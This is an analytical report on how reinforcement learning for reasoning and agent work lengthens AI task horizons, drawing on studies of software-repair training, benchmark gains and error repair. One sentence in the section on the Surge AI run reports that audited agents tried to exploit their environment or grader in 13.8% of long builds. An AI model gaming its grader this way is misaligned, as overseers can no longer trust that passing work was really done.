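This dispute affects whether withholding agent training would work. Pretraining data include a lot of code, many accounts of people fixing it and, increasingly, transcripts of other agents. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability, a base model may already have much of the ability a capable agent needs. Someone could then bring it out with a little fine-tuning, a better harness or many repeated attempts, and reasoning training might bring out part of it unintentionally. If agent training has to create the ability, an outsider would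 need suitable environments and a lot of compute to add what the developer left out.

The distinction between giving a model new abilities and making it use existing ones more reliably matters less in practice on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, the chance rises to 37%, even though the model has gained no new ability at any single step. Repeated attempts are no substitute for the training, because the untrained model would need about 26,000 of them for an even chance of succeeding once, as well as a way to recognize the successful attempt.

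Steps in real tasks aren't independent, and agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of random errors. But a bad habit, such as not checking every requirement, would also cause consistent failures. Training could remove that habit without teaching the model anything new about software.

### From small models to tasks of many hours

We can't estimate from the studies of mathematics training how much it would lengthen a frontier model's task horizon. They test models on questions that can be answered in one response, and most of their training runs lasted a few hundred steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Results on the effects of scale also conflict. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the area they trained on without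 a matching gain elsewhere.

In larger models, the direction of these results is more likely to hold than their magnitude. At 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics training improved performance on code but not on knowledge-heavy questions. At 14 billion, performance improved in mathematics and science but not in tool use. DeepSeek-R1, at 671 billion, gained far more in programming contests than in repairing real software. Models somewhat larger than R1 probably would not behave very differently after the same training.

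However, today's frontier models already have extensive agent training, which might make reasoning more useful to them. Kimi K2 Thinking's small gains in software repair are evidence against a large effect, but those benchmarks use fairly short tasks. Tasks that take many hours may depend more on planning and diagnosing unexpected failures.

There is some evidence on agent training at larger scale and over longer tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 software and command-line tasks at Surge AI. They updated only a small set of added weights, over 108 rounds of attempts. One test was SWE-Marathon, which gives an agent up to ten hours to build a complete system that might take an expert as much as 400 hours. None of the training tasks was that long, and the test harness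 was unfamiliar to the model. The model completed one of the 20 tasks before training and five after.

Four extra successes in a single run are too few to be convincing on their own. But the model also improved on the other five benchmarks, and the improvement across all the independent task sets is statistically significant. This makes it plausible that practice on shorter agent tasks lengthens the horizon on tasks outside the training data.

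The model had already been through Moonshot's own agent training, so the experiment measures the effect of additional agent training. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to finish its work more carefully. Running the original model many times on the four newly solved SWE-Marathon tasks would test this, since occasional successes would mean that it already had the ability to solve them. Training a second copy of the original model on mathematics for the same number of rounds would show whether reasoning training could have had the same effect.

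## Reinforcement learning on software tasks

Reasoning training and agent training are hardest to separate in software, because the same bug can be used for either and a model needs much of the same knowledge with or without a terminal. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so much of the growth in task horizons may come from training that is hard to classify.

### From contest problems to long builds

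Software exercises differ in how much a model does, and how much it finds out, before it has to submit:

| Exercise | What the model does | What it sees before grading |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problem | Writes one short program in a single reply | Only the problem |
| Patch written without running anything | Reads a bug report and some source files, then writes an edit in a single reply | The files, but no program output |
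| Repository task | Searches a project, edits files and runs tests through a terminal | The output of every command |
| Long build | Creates a complete system over several hours | The output of perhaps thousands of commands |

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the median number of steps at 187 for SWE-bench, the larger set of bugs from which SWE-bench Verified comes, and at 2,347 for their own benchmark of long builds. One of their 20 tasks is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many servers, in a different programming language. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours per task. Each of the 13 combinations of model and harness they tested solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

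The boundary between reasoning training and agent training falls between the unrun patch, which DeepSeek used in training R1, and the repository task.

### Rewarding patches without running them

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a model on real bug fixes without running any of them. The researchers, most of them at Meta, gathered about 11 million code changes that developers had merged into projects on GitHub, and selected well-documented bug fixes from these. Each exercise gave the model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a bug report and the full text of several files, including some that needed no change. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an edit, which a program then compared with the developers' own:

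R = −1 if the edit has the wrong format

R = s(edit, developers' edit) otherwise

Here s is a text-similarity score between 0 and 1. The method doesn't need a working copy of the software, so it can use almost any project. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a correct fix scores badly if it doesn't resemble the developers' fix.

Another version of the training gave a reward of 1 if the model's fix exactly matched the real one and 0 otherwise. Real fixes vary so much that the average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the resulting model was worse at repair than the one rewarded for similarity.

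After 1,600 training steps, the model trained on similarity fixed 34.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a single edit when given the right files, up from 5.4% before training. Much of this gain may come from formatting, since the share of edits in the correct format rose from 12.2% to 95.6%. Among correctly formatted edits, the success rate fell from about 44% to 36%. The original model may have managed the format mostly on easy bugs, so these figures don't prove that it was just as good at repair. A third version, trained by imitation, formatted 96.2% of its edits correctly but fixed only 29.6% of the bugs. The similarity-trained model's five-point lead over this version is better evidence that reinforcement learning improved its reasoning about code.

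Wei and colleagues then tested the model on subjects absent from its training. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. Formatting explains most of this gain too, because the original model scored 70.9% when the graders also accepted answers in another common format. The remaining gain of about three points is probably transfer from practice on patches. On predicting what a short program will output, the score rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, but the version trained by imitation reached 75.1%. Scores on general knowledge hardly changed.

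*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) also found little transfer from code to mathematics when small models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics did make them better at choosing between programs. One suggested reason for the difference is that unit tests give a noisier reward than an answer key, since a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

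### Single-step repair as preparation for agent work

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tested how much practice with single replies helps a model that later becomes an agent. The team, led from Moonshot AI, started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B base model and trained it in three stages:

- midtraining on about 150 billion tokens, nearly half of them from real code changes and the rest synthetic
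- imitation of DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning about bugs
- reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote either a bug fix or a test that reproduces a bug

In the last stage, the reward was 1 if the fix passed the project's tests and 0 otherwise. The model never saw the tests run.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had repaired software through a terminal. After training on all 5,016 trajectories, the model fixed 48.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, about as many as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They repeated the fine-tuning with fewer trajectories and starting from earlier versions of the model. With only 100 trajectories, the fully trained model matched the base model's best score, which had required all 5,016.

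Reasoning training does not account for all of this fiftyfold saving. With about 200 or more trajectories, the model that had only been midtrained adapted about as efficiently as the one that had completed all three stages. The midtraining data also included simulated agent work, in which the model opened files, searched them and made edits with imitation tools that could not run code. Yang and colleagues repeated these roughly 10 billion tokens four times, so agent practice made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion midtraining tokens.

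The later stages did help in long attempts. After fine-tuning on all the trajectories, the fully trained model kept solving more bugs beyond 70 turns, while the raw base model levelled off at around 50. But most of the fully trained model's advantage came from its first fix. Over three runs on each of 500 bugs, agents built from the base model had a correct fix before retesting 484 times, while agents built from the fully trained model had one 605 times. Work after that point added 94 successes for the first group and 113 for the second.

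Interaction helped the model find the cause of a bug in the algebra library SymPy. One parent class of the library's symbols lacked a declaration, and the bug report did not say which. Without a terminal, the model looked in the wrong files in all 40 attempts. As an agent, it tried a fix, saw that the fault was still there, and wrote a script that checked every parent class and identified the right one. Agents built from the earlier stages had the same tools and failed, so in this case the model needed both the terminal and the training in reasoning about bugs.

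### Training only inside environments

In Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the company and a research team called Agentica used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on 4,500 repository tasks, with no training on single replies or by imitation. The model could run shell commands, search, edit files and submit. It received a reward of 1 if its changes passed a sample of the project's tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, the agent, DeepSWE-Preview, fixed 42.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 23%.

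As training went on, the agent took more steps per task and wrote less reasoning at each one. It learned to write around 2,000 tokens when finding the cause of a bug but only 100 or 200 when running a script. Letting the finished agent write up to 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000 raised its score by at most two percentage points. The agent seems to have replaced some of its written reasoning with looking things up.

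Together AI's agent training still depended on reasoning training. Qwen3-32B could already reason at length, and when Together AI repeated the agent training with thinking turned off, the model improved little. This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of training reinforce each other, but it comes from one brief report of a failed attempt. Together AI suggests that a 32-billion-parameter model may be too small to do well without thinking, because Claude 4 did about equally well with and without it. Moonshot also made Kimi K2 a good software agent without long reasoning.

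The results depended heavily on the choice of tasks. Training on two other collections of repository tasks achieved little, often because every attempt at a task failed and the model had nothing to learn from.

### Surge AI's run on Kimi K2.7 Code

Mehta and colleagues addressed this problem in an October 2026 experiment at Surge AI by giving partial credit. They started with a much stronger agent, which Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.7-Code* (2026) describes as a coding-focused agent built on Kimi K2.6.

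In 1,000 of the 1,700 training tasks, the model had to change a real code repository. An expert wrote each request as a list of requirements, with details such as edge cases, output formats and what must stay the same. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour, and other tests checked that existing features still worked. In the other 700 tasks, the model had to produce a result through the command line, such as a file or a working program, and hidden checks inspected the final state of the machine.

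The reward for an attempt was

R = G × (1/N) Σⱼ Fⱼ

where N is the number of checks on the requested behaviour and Fⱼ is the score on check j, from 0 to 1. The gate G is 1 if every test of existing behaviour passes and 0 if any fails. An attempt that satisfies three of 12 checks earns 0.25. An attempt that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing features earns nothing, so the model cannot gain by trading old features for new ones. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so the gate did not apply to them.

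The model made eight attempts at each task. If all eight rewards are equal, none is above average and the model learns nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward and a probability q of passing, this happens with probability

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

which is 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05. The hardest tasks, which have the most left to teach, are therefore the ones most likely to be wasted. Suppose that one attempt satisfies nine of 12 checks and the other seven satisfy between three and six. Under pass or fail, all eight get 0. With partial credit, the best attempt earns 0.75 and becomes more likely. SWE-RL's exact-match reward failed for the same reason, and its similarity score was another form of partial credit.

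Mehta and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model with a pass-or-fail reward, so this calculation is the only evidence that partial credit helped in their run. A drawback of partial credit is that the reward counts checks rather than requirements, so a requirement with 16 checks is worth 16 times as much as one with a single check.

The run was small. The model went through the tasks about once, with 128 attempts per round, using 64 GPUs. Surge trained only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's large ones. For a 7,000-by-7,000 matrix, an adapter of the size used here has about 450,000 numbers to train instead of 49 million. Mehta and colleagues cite work by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, who found that such adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning because each attempt provides little information.

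### Gains on six benchmarks

DeepSWE in this table is a benchmark for adding new features to existing software, unrelated to the DeepSWE-Preview agent. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the gain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
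| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Half of the intervals include zero, because each benchmark is small and Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model only once on each. The combined results are much stronger evidence of a gain, with an average of 7.0 points across the five independent sets of tasks and an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. (Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the two count as one set.) Training on near copies of the test tasks is unlikely to explain the gain, since Surge had collected its tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out and found no overlap with any of them.

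Part of the 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could come from differences in test setup, because Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measured the score before training and Surge measured the score after it. On DeepSWE, Surge also tested the original model itself and got 26.5%, compared with the published 31.0%. That discrepancy makes the reported gain on DeepSWE look too small, but it also shows that two measurements of the same model can differ by 4.5 points.

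Two of the benchmarks used harnesses that were not part of the model's training, and it improved on both. It also took fewer steps, with the median falling from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. DeepSWE-Preview, by contrast, had learned to take more steps, perhaps because it began with little experience of exploring a repository, whereas Kimi K2.7 Code could already do this and had unnecessary steps to cut.

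### Four ways of almost finishing

Before the training, Kimi K2.7 Code's failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks usually came close to passing. In its 83 failed attempts, the model passed a median of 86% of the tests for the new feature, and in 84% of these attempts it broke nothing that had worked before. Mehta and colleagues read trajectories on the same tasks from before and after training and found four recurring faults.

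The original model sometimes missed a requirement while working on a task. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework, and the eighteenth was that two functions belong to a particular object. The model built nearly everything correctly but put the two functions elsewhere in the file, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them on the specified object and passed all 137.

In another task, default values had to work for functions with and without names. The original model wrote code that handled only functions without names and tested it only on those, so its tests all passed. After training, the model started with the named example in the request, then tried several other forms to see if any would break its code.

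The original model also did damage when asked to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without removing anything visible. It deleted two components and judged the deletion harmless. The trained model first identified what had to stay and then changed how the page displayed it.

The last fault was checking work against a mistaken assumption. The original model decided that a two-dimensional physics problem was effectively one-dimensional, wrote a one-dimensional solver and tested it on data based on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as a test. In a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a program to decompress files on a machine with no compressed files to test it on. It wrote a compressor first, then checked that its decompressor could recover the original files.

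The reward plausibly encourages each of these changes. A model that drops a requirement loses that requirement's share of the credit, the gate penalizes damage, and the model has to write its own tests because it can't see the hidden ones. All four changes involve checking work before submitting it, which a model could also partly learn from reasoning training.

These examples can't show how common the faults were, because Mehta and colleagues chose only tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved. Tasks that only the original model solved might reveal bad habits that the training introduced. For the long builds, it would also help to know how often the model tried to cheat, since Desai and colleagues found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of the runs they audited. Surge, which sells tasks like these, did not compare them with cheaper ones collected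 automatically, so the experiment doesn't show that expert-written tasks were necessary.

In Surge's earlier experiment, which trained a model on office work, Ritchie and colleagues compared statistics for all the model's SWE-Bench Pro attempts before and after training, rather than relying on selected examples. Although the training included no software tasks, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test nearly doubled, and its patches became shorter and closer to the developers' own.

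### Reasoning training or agent training?

SWE-RL is reasoning training, DeepSWE-Preview and the Surge run are agent training, and Kimi-Dev combines the two. A rule could use the same distinction, because a developer can record the inputs a model receives during training and an auditor could check the record.

The skills a model learns are harder to sort into reasoning and agent skills. In the Surge run, Kimi K2.7 Code wrote out its reasoning before each action, and the reward strengthened that reasoning along with the commands. Some skills, such as reading all 20 requirements and thinking of a case that would break one's own code, also help in a single reply. Others, such as noticing that a test still fails and looking elsewhere for the cause, require interaction. Surge could measure each group's share of the gain by having the model write patches without tools, as Bai and colleagues did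 with Kimi K2, both before and after training. Any improvement on those patches would be better reasoning learned from agent training.

Kimi-Dev suggests that training a model to write single patches prepares it to learn agent work. A developer that gave up agent training but kept training on software repair would therefore still make its model easier for others to turn into an agent. Reasoning training on mathematics alone might avoid much of this effect but leave the model worse at programming.

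### The price of adding agent skill

The Surge run started from a model that was already an agent, so it can't show the cost of turning a pure reasoner into one. The other experiments are closer to the case of a developer who releases a reasoning model without agent training. Together AI trained DeepSWE-Preview on 64 GPUs for six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is less than $20,000, excluding failed runs, salaries and the machines that ran the software. The final fine-tuning of Kimi-Dev took at most two hours. Dettmers (2026) reports that five researchers at the research institute Ai2 built a family of coding agents with 32 GPUs.

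Fine-tuning a model on a stronger agent's trajectories may be cheaper still. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a public collection of trajectories that passed their tests. Fine-tuning on it brought Qwen3-32B, the base model for DeepSWE-Preview, to 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-Preview had reached 59% only by making 16 attempts at each bug and choosing the best. So if a model's weights are public and stronger agents exist to copy, a developer who leaves out agent training does little to stop others from turning the model into a capable agent for repairing software.

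A small training run can help a model finish tasks that it had nearly completed before, but it may help less on harder ones. After Surge's small run, Kimi K2.7 Code scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, slightly above the 80.4% that was the best result with the same harness on the benchmark's public leaderboard in mid-2026. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 7.6%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model listed by Artificial Analysis, scores 67.2%.

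## Backtracking and self-checking, with and without written reasoning

Surge AI's reward encouraged Kimi K2.7 Code to find its own mistakes before submitting. Reasoning training has a similar effect, because a model that catches its mistakes in mathematics gets more answers right. There are many chances to make mistakes in a long task, so training on mathematics could lengthen task horizons considerably if the habit carries over to work in a terminal.

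*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines backtracking as explicitly revising an approach after detecting an error, and verification as systematically checking intermediate results. It studies both in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a model might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, using all four numbers. If it tries (30 − 25) × 4 + 3, it can verify the attempt by calculating that this makes 23, which is too low. It can then backtrack and move the 3 inside the brackets, since (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32.

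Kwa and colleagues describe a terminal task in which models had to debug a small amount of Python. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, then tried several times to move it with an editing command, which produced indentation errors and duplicate functions. Eventually it stopped patching and rewrote the whole file. The model relied on Python's error messages for much of its checking, and it backtracked by rewriting the file. On the same task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never worked out what was wrong, despite many attempts.

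### How repair lengthens a task

A model with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it repairs none of its errors. If it catches and repairs half of them, one step in 200 leaves a lasting error, and the success rate rises to 0.995^100, about 61%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. With accuracy p at each step, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

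H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of s = 0.5, the horizon H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 138 at 99.5%. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 / (ε(1 − c)), where ε is the error rate per step and c is the share of errors that the model repairs. Repairing half of all errors therefore doubles the horizon, and repairing 90% multiplies it by ten.

Checking can also do harm. A model that gets 99% of steps right makes about two mistakes in 200 steps. If it catches and fixes one of them but wrongly "corrects" one good step, it is no more accurate than before. In practice, models that correct their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less so, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents.

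The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but errors often share a cause, such as a misread requirement. Suppose a model can repair every error in half of its tasks and none in the other half. Its average success rate on 100-step tasks is then 68%, higher than before, but half of the tasks are as hard as they were without repair.

The risk of failure isn't constant either. Toby Ord had earlier proposed that agents face the same risk throughout a task. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with

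P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where t is the task's length in human time and λ sets the scale. A k of 1 means constant risk, and a k below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon, instead of the 25% that constant risk implies, but only 63% of tasks half as long, instead of 71%.

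How much better repair lengthens the horizon depends on why the risk of failure falls. If later steps really are safer, halving the risk at every step multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. If the risk is constant within each task but some tasks are much harder than others, halving it only doubles the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found consistent successes and failures on individual tasks, which point towards the second explanation.

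Hamilton also found that k has barely changed as models improved. Newer models have a lower risk at every stage, which could mean they make fewer errors or repair more of them. Distinguishing between these explanations requires records of individual errors.

### Errors made and errors repaired

For *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues collected such records from agents working in browsers, documents and spreadsheets. Two language models marked each error and noted whether the agent later fixed it without help, and three researchers checked every label. The table covers attempts at tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen. The per-attempt figures are calculated from their counts.

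| Model | Attempts | Errors per attempt | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 1.93 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 1.01 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 0.79 | 61% | 0.31 |

Between the two Claude models, unrepaired errors fell by two-thirds. On a log scale, making fewer errors accounts for 58% of that fall and repairing a larger share of them for 42%. Both models could already reason at length, so the introduction of reasoning training can't explain the difference, but more reasoning training or more agent training might.

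Half of the repairs took two steps or fewer, but the slowest took 78. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 21% of those in which they repaired none and 18% of those in which they repaired only some. Attempts with unrepaired errors were probably on harder tasks, so these figures overstate the effect of repair itself. They still suggest that repairing most errors helps little if one serious error remains.

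A model that reasons well can still fail to repair its errors. Duan and colleagues found that GPT-5, running with medium reasoning effort, repaired only 33% of its errors on a set of web tasks, though they may have missed some repairs because the records of these runs lacked screenshots. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, made errors in 79% of its attempts on one tool-use benchmark and 96% on another, and often failed to recover from them.

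### Learning to backtrack

In their main experiment, Gandhi and colleagues found that reasoning training helped a model more if it already backtracked and checked its work. They gave two similarly sized base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on the game Countdown. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had backtracked and verified far more often. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts, and Llama showed little of this behaviour to strengthen.

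The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these behaviours. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, while placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30 to 35%, so the improvement came from the behaviours rather than from correct examples or longer responses. In some of the examples, Claude also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target. When all four behaviours were present, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

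Many models have some ability to correct errors but don't apply it to their own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error) / (success after the user's error)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 40% of its own has a blind spot of 50%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76%.

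Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning collections contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contains 30 such words in one collection of reasoning models' output and 170 in another. Reasoning training could therefore help an agent by activating an ability it already has. But activating that ability would not be enough for most real mistakes. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, as though a user had made them, the models caught only 4 to 11%.

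An agent also needs to recognize errors that have no counterpart in mathematics. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, compared successful and failed web searches and identified four useful behaviours:

- verifying information across sources
- judging how reliable a source is
- adapting the search to what it has turned up
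- recovering from earlier mistakes

An agent might, for example, realize that it had added an irrelevant name to its last query and remove it.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on searches that showed all four behaviours, then trained them with reinforcement learning. The models did 37% better on three web benchmarks than copies that had only the reinforcement learning. As in Countdown, fine-tuning on searches that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. The copies that weren't fine-tuned never developed the behaviours. Qwen3 models already reason at length, so learning to check mathematics apparently didn't lead the Qwen3 copy to check its searches. But both models are small, and a larger one might generalize better.

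Copying only successful attempts is a poor way to teach a model to recover from errors. In Jin and colleagues' collection of searches by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 36% of a random sample showed recovery from an error, compared with 28% of searches with correct answers. Many successful searches had no error to recover from. A developer who starts agent training by having the model imitate only a stronger model's successes may therefore leave out some of the most useful examples.

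### Rechecking an answer rarely changes it

The visible checking in a chain of thought may improve answers less than it appears to. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of these reflections did not change whether the answer was right, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

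*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit for DeepSeek-R1. When R1 checked its work after answering, it fixed only five failed answers, and in all five it changed only the formatting. Prompting it to find the cause of an error and consider alternatives could help, which suggests that its usual checks were too shallow.

Kang and colleagues also trained models to imitate solutions with either one or six candidate answers. The models trained on six, which involved more reflection, scored about four points higher in mathematics. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from correcting wrong ones.

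This weakens the argument that reasoning training teaches a general skill of recovering from mistakes, but doesn't refute it. Kang and colleagues counted everything before the first answer as forward reasoning, so they would not have counted any corrections by a model that abandoned three approaches before finding a solution. Agents usually correct mistakes in the middle of a task, which is more like this earlier backtracking than like rereading a finished answer.

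### Long sums with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models keep carrying out steps when a task requires no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

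The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the earlier answers in the models' history with errors. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns in pretraining to continue a text in the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Larger models handled long histories better, but even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 did worse when their history contained errors.

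With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models no longer had this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is good evidence that reasoning can keep a model's earlier mistakes from lowering its later accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models had learned to repair those mistakes. Their written reasoning never referred back to earlier answers, and the harness deleted the reasoning from previous turns, so the models may have worked out each total afresh. When models ran without thinking, showing them only their most recent turns also reduced the problem.

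Asking models to check their own totals worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, and the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't prevent self-conditioning in Gemma3 either. The protection seems to come from reasoning training combined with having thinking turned on, because the same Qwen3 models were vulnerable with it turned off.

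Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The counts were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini rank in the same order on METR's time horizons, but GPT-5's count is 18 times Gemini's, while its horizon is only about 3.5 times as long.

DeepSeek's models show an even greater mismatch. V3 couldn't reliably add four numbers when it had to answer directly, whereas R1 could add more than 100. Yet R1's horizon was at most about 1.5 times V3's, partly because METR's harness let V3 write out plans and the adding test did not. But an agent rarely needs to add 100 numbers by reasoning when it could write a short program, so executing steps reliably while reasoning is only a small part of what METR's tasks require.

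Self-conditioning may also affect agents on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures from three benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of those on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These estimates are rough because an agent may repeat a mistake either by following its own example or because it still holds the mistaken belief that caused it.

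Repaired errors seem less harmful. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that had repaired an error went on to repair 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. The agents may have learned from the first repair, but some types of error are also easier to repair, and these would appear more often among the same-type errors.

### METR's comparison of failed runs

Kwa and colleagues at METR looked directly for a change in how agents respond to mistakes. They took a random sample of failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, and gave each failure one label.

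| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repeated failed actions fell from 39% of failures to 6%, which is unlikely to be chance even in samples this small. The drop would fit with reasoning training having taught o1 to backtrack. But METR ran o1 in its special harness, whose planning and voting make it harder to repeat the same command indefinitely, whatever the model has learned.

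Agents had also begun to get better at recovering from mistakes before o1. Kwa and colleagues noticed the improvement starting with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Neither GPT-4o nor the Claude model that rewrote its Python file produced long chains of thought. Something other than reasoning training started the improvement, though reasoning training may have added to it.

Early abandonment rose from 26% of GPT-4's failures to 50% of o1's. Much of this rise comes from the labelling, because each failure has only one label and a fall in one category raises the share of the others. When repeated actions are excluded, abandonment accounts for eight of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%). The o1 failures were also on harder tasks. There is no clear evidence that o1 gave up more readily than GPT-4.

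METR's label for abandoned runs also covers agents that submitted a solution without checking it, or before looking at all the code and information they needed. Half of o1's failures therefore involved giving up or checking too little, even though it was trained to reason at length. If o1 had learned to verify its work in mathematics, it didn't do so consistently as an agent.

### Horizons without written reasoning

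Another approach is to test what a model can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research did this in its June 2026 study, estimating task horizons with METR's method. The study measured the length of each question by how long people take to answer it with a calculator, pencil and paper. Where no human timings existed, the researchers used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour. Since 2019, the horizon had doubled every 373 days. A second measure rated each question by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days.

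Agents that can write out their reasoning have improved on METR's software tasks about twice as fast as models without written reasoning have improved on Redwood's questions. Redwood gives the agents' doubling time as 182 days. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Redwood concludes that most capability gains since then have come from written reasoning. The difference in pace is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the slower doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. METR's agents also had tools, which most of Redwood's questions do not involve.

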